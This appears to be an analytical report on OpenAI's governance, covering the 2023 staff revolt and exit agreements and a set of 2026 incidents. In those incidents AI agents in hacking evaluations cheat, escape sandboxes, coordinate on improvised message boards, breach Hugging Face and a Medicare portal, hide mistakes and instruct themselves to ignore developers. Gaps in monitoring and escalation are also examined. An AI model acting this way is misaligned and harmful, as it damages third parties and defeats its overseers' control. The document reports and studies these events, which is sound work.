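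The share sale depended on whether Altman returned. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that he would, but had not yet sent the money. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, called the deal "as good as dead" without him. Private trading in OpenAI's shares had recently valued the company at more than $100 billion, but it dried up on the day the board dismissed him.

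On Sunday the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. He replaced Mira Murati, who had planned to rehire Altman. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI unit.

The next day staff sent the board a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft, they wrote, had "assured us there are positions for all OpenAI employees". By that evening 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Fortune (2023) credited Microsoft's offer with forcing the board to act. The offer made the threat believable because people who might have hesitated to resign without another job now had one waiting.

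Sutskever and Murati both signed, although the directors had relied on their evidence when they dismissed Altman. Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions.

Investors also wanted Altman back. Some considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, which, according to the South China Morning Post, seemed designed to pressure the board. Shontell wrote that, as she understood it, a venture capital firm had helped draft the staff letter. She did not name the firm or say how she knew. If she was right, people who stood to lose a great deal of money helped write the letter.

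After Altman returned, the share sale went through in February 2024 at the planned $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

### Why the staff signed

Some employees later admitted that money mattered. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* relays a Business Insider report in which an unnamed employee said Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Wccftech's summary of the same report adds that others had felt pressure to sign. These remarks come from a handful of anonymous people, whereas more than 700 signed the open letter.

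The letter does not mention the share sale. In it, the staff complained that the directors had given no written evidence for their allegations and had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They also told the directors they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", in a passage quoted by InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Employees with no shares might have written much the same letter if their board had removed a popular chief executive and refused to say why.

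The number of signatures also suggests that money was not the only reason people signed. OpenAI had hired quickly that year, so many signatories probably had few vested units or none. One signature among hundreds was also unlikely to change the outcome. If it raised the chance of Altman's return by a tenth of a percentage point, it was worth $1,000 to someone hoping for a $1 million sale. But signing carried little risk once Microsoft had offered everyone a job, and refusing would have been awkward when almost all of their colleagues had signed.

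Fear for the company is the hardest motive to separate from money, because the collapse that Murati feared would have both ended the staff's work and made their units worthless. Nobody has published the signatories' holdings, so it is unclear whether people with nothing to sell signed as readily as people with millions at stake. The sale seems to have strengthened a revolt that would probably have happened anyway.

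The episode is poor evidence that shares made staff hide safety problems. Most signatories did not know what the directors had heard about Altman, and the complaints had already reached the board. The sale mattered later, when the directors tried to act on those complaints and needed the staff to keep working. A fuller explanation might have persuaded some staff, but the directors could not have promised that the sale would go ahead, because Thrive was free to withdraw.

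A pending sale may still discourage employees from reporting concerns to the board. After November 2023, an OpenAI employee with a serious complaint about the chief executive knew that if the board acted on it, she and her colleagues could lose their payout. That seems likely to make some people wait until the sale is over, though no one has measured the effect.

### What the exit agreements required

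In May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed that people leaving OpenAI had to accept lifelong restrictions or risk losing equity they had already earned. The table lists the main terms of the exit letter and contract that OpenAI used that year (OpenAI, 2024).

| Part of the documents | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Exit letter | The employee must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units. |
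| Clause 1 | In return for signing, the employee keeps those units. |
| Clause 5 | The employee may give information to government agencies, but gives up any money an agency recovers on the employee's behalf. |
| Clause 6 | The employee gives up legal claims against OpenAI, including whistleblowing claims, except those the law does not allow anyone to waive. |
| Clause 10 | The employee keeps the terms secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. |
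| Clause 11 | If the employee breaks the agreement, OpenAI can recover the units and its legal costs. |
| Clause 12 | The employee keeps internal information confidential, including policies and operational procedures, unless the chief operating officer agrees in writing. |
| Clause 14 | The employee makes no disparaging statements to third parties in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The clause has no end date. |

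Companies often pay departing staff extra in return for silence, but OpenAI offered nothing extra, because the units in clause 1 had already vested. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Clause 10 hid the arrangement from outsiders, because a former employee would break the agreement by explaining her silence.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI also gave people only seven days to sign the documents, although the exit letter allowed 60. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI warned him in new documents that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his units but might have waited years for a chance to sell them. OpenAI replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this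 to change.

The exit terms mainly silenced people who had already left. They probably did not stop a former employee from writing privately to a director about a dangerous test, because clause 14 covers statements to third parties and a director is part of the company. But someone with millions of dollars at stake might not have wanted to rely on that reading. The terms also prevented former staff from informing directors indirectly, by talking to journalists whose stories the directors would read. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later told The New York Times about the test in India, had refused to sign the terms.

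Another provision could have affected current staff. According to Vox, the holding company's agreements let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". An engineer considering raising a concern above her manager could therefore fear losing pay she had already earned as well as her job. OpenAI says it has never taken away anyone's vested equity, and it is not known to have done so.

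### Who refused and what executives knew

Most of the departing employees gave in and signed, according to Vox. Kokotajlo said publicly that by leaving without signing he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum. OpenAI later said it had cancelled nobody's units, which suggests that he kept his, but he could not have known he would when he refused to sign.

The day after Piper's article appeared, Altman wrote that he was embarrassed by the provision on cancelling equity. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had noticed the provision about a month earlier and that it dated from 2019.

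Vox then published documents that made these statements harder to believe. Kwon had signed an exit letter containing the 60-day condition, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the release. Altman's signature was on the holding company's April 2023 agreements, which contained the provisions on cancelling equity and blocking sales. Vox asked how those clauses could have got there without his knowledge. Kwon apologised for the distress but did not answer directly.

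Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to read the terms, but it does not prove that he did, since busy executives do sign long contracts unread. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was. The claim is unproven, and Fortune (2025), which reported the declaration, noted that Markov then worked at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. The published documents do not show whether any outside director knew about the exit terms, so they cannot establish that managers hid the terms from the board.

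OpenAI may have banned disparagement to protect its reputation, which helps a company raise money and recruit. But no published message explains why it wrote the clauses in 2019, three years before ChatGPT made it a major business, and lawyers may simply have drafted the strictest contract they could.

### The release, the open letter and the complaint

OpenAI abandoned the terms on 23 May 2024. In a memo reported by NBC Los Angeles, it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses unless the agreement also barred OpenAI from disparaging them. Former employees still had to keep internal information confidential, so they could now say that they distrusted OpenAI's safety work but risked a lawsuit if they gave the details.

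Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies tackled that problem in an open letter on 4 June. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and asked them to accept four principles:

- no agreements that ban criticism over risks, and no retaliation through people's vested pay
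- an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- a culture in which staff can raise such concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

The second principle matters most for directors, because it would let staff reach them without going through a manager. OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, but The Decoder pointed out that Altman sat on the committee. An employee worried about his conduct would have had little reason to trust the committee.

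Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously. The only current employee to give his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose parent company is publicly traded, so its staff do not depend on tender offers to sell their shares. This fits the idea that a company's control over share sales keeps employees quiet, but one named signatory is very little evidence, and the four at OpenAI may simply have feared losing their jobs.

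In a letter of 1 July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They had already filed a formal complaint. They alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. Clause 5 of the 2024 exit contract supports part of the first allegation but not the second, since it expressly allowed people to give agencies information. The complaint also covered other agreements, including those that staff signed while employed. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement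 terms.

On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities and whether OpenAI had let them (Grassley, 2024). The questions about requests are more useful for judging the damage. A contract can discourage reports even if the company never enforces it, but a record of refused requests would show that OpenAI had blocked reports.

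### Larger stakes since 2024

Employee share sales have since grown much larger. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares. Later that month, the company became a public benefit corporation and replaced the profit units with ordinary stock. Reuters reported at the time that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. Anthropic went public before OpenAI, in November 2026.

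A stock market listing removes some of the pressure that OpenAI's directors faced in 2023. No single buyer can call off the sale of employees' shares, so dismissing a chief executive would lower the share price but would not block employees' only chance to sell. Some risk remains, especially soon after a listing. Anthropic's staff had to keep most of their shares until at least the first quarterly results. During that wait, an employee who reports a serious incident to the board could cost herself and her colleagues a lot of money.

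New employees usually have to stay for a minimum period before any of their shares vest, so someone dismissed five months into a six-month wait gets none. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its six-month minimum. The company wanted new staff to take risks without fear of losing their first shares. This should also make it slightly less risky for them to raise unwelcome concerns, though they could still lose later shares.

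Anthropic kept a six-month minimum before equity vested, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 after four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He warned that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight, but said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He still held shares in his previous employer, OpenAI, so he had a financial interest in the industry.

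Coxon's resignation shows that unvested shares do not silence everyone, and apparently shares do not silence everyone who stays, either. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger presumably had a large holding, and the listing was about two months away. But both men were warning about the dangers of AI in general, which Anthropic's leaders had often discussed in public. Reporting a particular incident that the company had kept quiet would have been a harder test of whether shares silence employees.

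## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI repository Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that OpenAI ran in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off. Many had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they looked for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet, shared tips on an improvised message board, and took credentials and private code from Hugging Face's servers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. It also reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model, which OpenAI says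 it never planned to release.

OpenAI's 38-page technical report, published on 26 August, gives an unusually good record of what staff noticed. It is the company's account of its own conduct, and it contains very little about the directors.

### What staff noticed and when

OpenAI worked out many of the agents' movements only afterwards, so the date of an action is often earlier than the date anyone learned of it.

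| Date | What happened | Who is known to have noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file. | Nobody |
| About 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission. | One OpenAI team, which also sees an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious scanning of OpenAI's research network. | On-call staff, who trace it to ExploitGym and advise that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
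| 4 July | Agents crash the internal software store that they are using as a message board. | Responders, who find the next day that someone has gained administrator control of the store |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations. | The staff who approve the restart |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in. | OpenAI staff, who contact Hugging Face the next day as a customer to check whether OpenAI's own data is affected |
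| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. | Responders, who begin stopping ExploitGym within six hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in. | Responders, who tell Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. | The public |

One team saw part of the problem about 46 days before the attack began, and the on-call staff saw more of it 14 days before. OpenAI connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face 69 days after their first message and seven days after the attack ended. It went public within a day of making the connection, five days after Hugging Face's announcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

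In a notice dated 21 July and later updated, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That fairly describes the 19 July alert, which concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems. But according to the technical report, nothing about that alert pointed to Hugging Face at the time. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and exchanged information with Hugging Face.

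OpenAI was much slower to describe the earlier failures, speaking publicly about the May message boards at a security conference in August. This roughly fits the rule about delay, since Hugging Face had its own evidence of the break-in, while nobody outside OpenAI had comparable evidence of the message boards. The delay is only weak evidence of a financial motive, because staff who thought the earlier events were trivial would also have had no reason to announce them.

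The clearest failure of escalation happened between 27 June and 5 July. On 27 June the responders worked out that agents were using the software store both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. By 5 July the store had crashed and OpenAI had opened a security incident, yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know the message board existed. Their teams closed the known security holes and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents were back on the internet and had built a new board.

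*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary OpenAI published alongside the technical report, also omits the 27 June alert. Its timeline of 16 events goes straight from 26 June to 4 July. Someone who read only the summary would learn that one team had seen warning signs in May and that leaders had missed their significance in July, but not that responders had examined the evaluation in between and let it run. A director given a similar summary would have had no reason to ask about that decision, though OpenAI may well have given its directors more detail than it gave the public.

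### The employees who asked for more monitoring

Two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the break-in to warn about poor monitoring, and were told that the tests had to move quickly for the release. The New York Times saw the messages and published the employees' account on 29 September 2026. In the version reprinted by DT Next, they say no extra security measures followed. Two employees also said that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company had dismissed their questions or acted on them too slowly.

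OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri pointed to the company's internal channels for such concerns. He said the company had slowed some of its AI development, was strengthening security in research and testing, and recognised "a need to move faster" on its security practices. The article reports no denial that the emails exist.

This exchange is the most direct evidence of schedule pressure in OpenAI's case, and the investigators at Cruise quoted nothing like it.

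The article only paraphrases the executives' reply, however, and does not make clear whether the date mattered because of revenue, rivals or an earlier promise. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of an AI security firm, told the Times that OpenAI seemed to have "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". Saxe is an outsider and does not claim to know what the executives were thinking. The Times discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

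The executives were reportedly talking about models they wanted to release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to sell, so a launch date for a commercial model does not directly explain why staff let the prototype keep running.

But the employees had warned about the right kind of weakness. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from this incident. Even a less effective monitor might have given staff a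 second warning after the restart.

OpenAI could also be slow to handle warnings from outside. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security risks, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats on a compromised device. He told the Times that his report stalled in the official system until he contacted Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, and friends at the company. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey first called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, then apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Pusateri said OpenAI took immediate action on flaws that outside researchers reported. Wardle's account suggests that personal contacts could get a warning handled faster than the official system, though neither episode involves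 a release date or the directors.

### What the directors knew

It is unclear from the published account of the employees' emails whether the executives passed the warning to the board. OpenAI staff told the Times that Stuckey and Greg Brockman made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. If that is right, Altman may have known too little about the problem to brief the directors.

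The directors most likely to hear about a failed sandbox are those on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which reviews safety and can halt a model's release. The earliest firm date for its involvement is 24 July, when a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". In its notice dated 21 July, OpenAI also wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new restrictions, but it revised that page several times and may have added the sentence later.

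The committee therefore knew about the break-in within four days of OpenAI discovering its own role, and it may have known on the first day. These statements describe the response to the break-in. Neither they nor the technical report indicate whether anyone told the committee about the May observation, the 27 June alert or the July outage when they happened. The technical report describes regular reports to "executive leadership" during the response but gives no date for the first report to directors.

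If the committee first heard about the problem on 20 July, it heard almost eight weeks after an OpenAI team had seen agents on the internet, and two weeks after OpenAI had told JFrog, the company that makes the software store, about a flaw the agents had exploited. Telling a supplier about a flaw is standard security practice, and OpenAI did it within about a day of the investigation. Its published reports describe no comparable routine for telling directors that agents have escaped a sandbox.

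In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, wrote that it did not know whether the committee had played any role in the events before the break-in or been told of the earlier sandbox failures. Board papers are normally private, so the lack of a public record is poor evidence that the committee was uninformed. The coalition asked OpenAI to explain how it had kept the committee informed as it discovered each incident, and what the committee had done, in the company's first annual report on its mission, due about a year after the October 2025 conversion.

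The committee appears to get information before a launch. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally asked to delay a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. But a research prototype with no launch date might never come up for such a review. The committee's authority covers model development as well as release, so it could have asked about the prototype, but only if it knew there was something to ask about.

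Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter can also attend meetings of the for-profit company's board and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. That access would help only if managers had told the for-profit board about the June alert. Every other nonprofit director already sits on both boards.

No published account shows that anyone decided to keep the early signals from the committee, for commercial or other reasons. There is reasonable evidence of commercial pressure on testing and good evidence that information stalled below the leaders who handled incidents. The published accounts do not show what information reached the directors before 20 July.

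### Did staff understand what they were seeing?

OpenAI's explanation is that its staff did not understand what the early signals meant. According to its summary, when evaluations resumed in July, the company had not yet understood the "broader containment and alignment implications" of the message board and the internet access.

This is quite believable for the 27 June alert. The tool had detected a port sweep, in which a program checks which entry points on a network are open, and a hacking test can easily produce one. Staff were also used to agents cheating. OpenAI describes cheating as a long-standing problem in AI research, and Not For Private Gain quotes an employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". People who regularly see strange behaviour may stop treating it as unusual. The June alert came on a Saturday, and the alerts of 5 and 19 July came on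 Sundays, but OpenAI does not say whether weekend staffing made a difference.

Staff did act on the parts they understood. On 5 July they took the compromised software store offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and the next day they reported the flaw to JFrog. People trying to hide a break-in would not behave this way. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack "an absolutely wild incident". If it surprised a specialist in AI risk, the on-call staff could in good faith have failed to see it coming. But the staff had information in June that the specialist lacked.

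There was also far too much material for anyone to read. OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and many individual records ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and knew what they were looking for, but still had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Some evidence was easy to understand once someone opened the right record. For example, the investigators saw the log of the agent believed to have first gained administrator access, on 26 June. In it, the agent works out that agents working on other tasks have made a bulletin board and are trying to help one another.

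The logs were so large that staff can be excused for not reading that passage. Their size is a weaker excuse for the events of early July, because responders had already identified the message board without reading it. By 7 July they also knew that someone had taken administrator control of the store. Resuming the evaluations after two days of repairs looks more like a misjudgement about whether the repairs were enough than a failure to notice the problem. The leaders would have struggled to make that judgement well if nobody had told them that the agents were cooperating.

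OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, published the same day, says they "should have". In the summary, OpenAI also admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Not For Private Gain argues that the details strongly suggest the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. "Foreseeable" seems too strong based on the 27 June alert alone. After the discovery of 5 July it seems about right, at least for another escape from the sandbox, even if not for an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

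The outside investigation cannot settle the matter, because OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the records that Wijk and colleagues reviewed dated from 7 July or later, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Several OpenAI researchers told them that models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The investigators do not say when the researchers learned this, so it may have been after May.

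Wijk and colleagues disclose the pressures on their own work. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They write that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

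Even if staff honestly misunderstood the signals, commercial pressure could have contributed. OpenAI had not extended its monitors to these evaluations, and it does not explain why. If the reason was a release schedule, staff would have misunderstood the signals partly because managers had been in a hurry. The employees' emails make that more likely, but the Times does not identify the tests they were about. The on-call staff's messages from 27 June and a record of who approved the restart on 7 July, and what they had been told, would be better evidence, but OpenAI's reports include neither.

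OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a problem and who can stop or restart an evaluation. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The published plan sets no time limit for telling the directors.

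## Other AI incidents of 2026 and how long disclosure took

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers about models that tried to cheat on hacking tests. The models left their test environments and broke into other companies' networks, sometimes by impersonating people. Google later confirmed an incident of its own.

If commercial pressure delays bad news, the companies under the most pressure should take the longest to disclose it. The table lists the 2026 dates needed to check this.

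| Case | Event | Company learned | Told those affected | Told the public | What prompted disclosure | Notice to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September, by Australia's prime minister | OpenAI's review of old test runs | Not public |
| OpenAI, German wiki | May | Not public | Unclear | Early September | A Reuters report | Not public |
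| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic's own announcement, nine days after OpenAI's on Hugging Face | Not public |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Unclear | By early September | Unclear | Early September | Unclear | Not public |
| Meta | Months earlier | By 5 August | Unclear | 5 August | Meta's own disclosure, 15 days after OpenAI's on Hugging Face | Not public |
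| Google | May | By September | Unclear | September | A Wall Street Journal report | Not public |

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards of the company's public models. It failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

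Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of Australian government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency.

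Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had thought of it as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

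Checking the facts is a good reason to delay for a few days but a weaker one for four weeks. The company did have a lot to check, though. It has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of records. The Medicare case may simply have been in a long queue.

During the wait, on 3 September, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model, according to AFP. OpenAI emailed Services Australia a week later. In the published accounts of his testimony, Kwon did not connect the two events or say when OpenAI's directors heard about the breach. The Safety and Security Committee may have heard early, because it was already overseeing the response to the Hugging Face break-in that had led to the review.

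The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact "low" and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Nobody in that chain had a product to launch, so nine days is a rough guide to how long a warning can take to reach the top of a large organisation that has no profit motive. OpenAI took longer, at 29 days, though that included investigating the breach as well as reporting it.

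Officials also worried about publicity. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The Australian government may therefore have caused some of the delay in telling the public.

OpenAI has since become faster. Kwon said that it now monitors models in training as they run, and had told the New South Wales government about a separate hack within 48 hours. He also promised to notify victims immediately, even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). These changes address the earlier delay if missing facts and poor monitoring caused it. But by October OpenAI also faced a hostile parliament and a government considering new laws, which gave it a strong reason to be prompt.

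### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. According to Anadolu Agency, the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of reusable code, and the package ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident in September.

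Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. Not For Private Gain writes that both Anthropic's and Meta's models got into other organisations' systems after someone accidentally left them outside a sandbox. This was a more mundane failure than the one at OpenAI, whose agents escaped their sandbox themselves. The coalition considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact.

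The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face on 21 July led its competitors to act. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that after the break-in his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none. If a similar search uncovered the three breaches, Anthropic may have known about them for only a few days before announcing them.

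Another possible, less flattering explanation is that companies waited to disclose their incidents until other bad news was out. In the model by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, executives release bad news when everyone else's news is bad. By late July OpenAI's agents were already in the headlines, so a company with a smaller incident could disclose it with less damage to its reputation. Both explanations predict a cluster of announcements, and telling them apart would require internal messages showing when each company found its incident.

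Google confirmed its May incident only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. This order of events doesn't show when Google's managers learned of the incident or whether Alphabet's directors knew about it. A company that confirms an incident after a press report may have been hiding it, or may have decided months earlier that it was too minor to announce.

OpenAI gave the second of these explanations for the German wiki. Two outside researchers found about 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents on a dormant website, which the agents had used as a message board for getting around restrictions, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face affair. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described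 publicly. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that a spokesperson also said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

This is the only case in the table where a news organisation has reported that a company's leaders knew and chose to stay silent. If the report is right, they may have wanted to protect OpenAI's reputation during a bad month. They may also have sincerely thought that 15,000 odd edits to an abandoned website did not matter.

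### OpenAI's six reports and its new deadlines

After the wiki story, OpenAI promised rules for disclosing misbehaviour that falls short of a security breach. It published them on 16 September with reports on six incidents. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the date OpenAI discovered each incident, so the delays before disclosure can be calculated.

| What the models did | Discovered | Days until 16 September |
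|---|---|---|
| Agents working together shared files through public websites, despite instructions to use only local files | 16 April | 153 |
| A model used someone's exposed API key (a code that gives access to an online service), then made up earnings figures | 25 May | 114 |
| Models uploaded material to public websites so that they could cite it or search for it | 25 May | 114 |
| Models used OpenAI's internal software store as a message board | 25 May | 114 |
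| Models in training left instructions in their own summaries to hide mistakes | 9 July | 69 |
| An unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore OpenAI's developers | 9 August | 38 |

The figure for the message board overstates the delay, because OpenAI had already described the incident at a security conference in August. The uploads took longer to discover than to disclose. They happened in October 2025 and January 2026, and the first went unnoticed for about seven months.

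The last incident in the table is the most commercially awkward, because customers started using a related model before they could read about the problem. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) identifies the model involved as a member of the Astra family. OpenAI found the problem on 9 August, began rolling out Astra on 3 September and published the incident 13 days later. It says the released version never gave itself such instructions. At about the time of the launch, it had also warned that Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight, but it had not yet published this example.

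Under OpenAI's new process, any employee can flag a suspected case. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation. Cases ready for disclosure should become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, follow a slower timeline, although OpenAI may publish an early notice. Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

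These targets are much shorter than OpenAI's recent delays. Even the 38-day case took about 27 business days, more than twice the longer target. But the slower track covers the cases where outsiders have the most at stake. It would have included the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach presumably would have been on it too. Two days after OpenAI announced the targets, an aide to the Australian minister responsible for Medicare asked which one applied to the breach. By then OpenAI had told the agency about the breach, but had not included it among the six.

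None of the steps in these press accounts involves the board. Safety managers decide what to publish, and appeals go to executives, who may want to protect a launch. An employee who flags a case under the September process could therefore see it published within days, and the directors might read about it at the same time as everyone else. OpenAI has a separate policy for employees who raise concerns, and AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, says reviews under that policy could involve the Safety and Security Committee.

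### Do the delays follow commercial pressure?

OpenAI and Anthropic probably had the most to lose, because both depend on selling AI and needed investors' money. Anthropic was months from its stock market listing. OpenAI was reportedly planning one for 2027 or sooner, and in mid-September Altman said it would not happen in 2026, calling the moment "ill-advised" given events in AI safety. Both are public benefit corporations with extra protection against investors' demands. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose Anthropic's directors.

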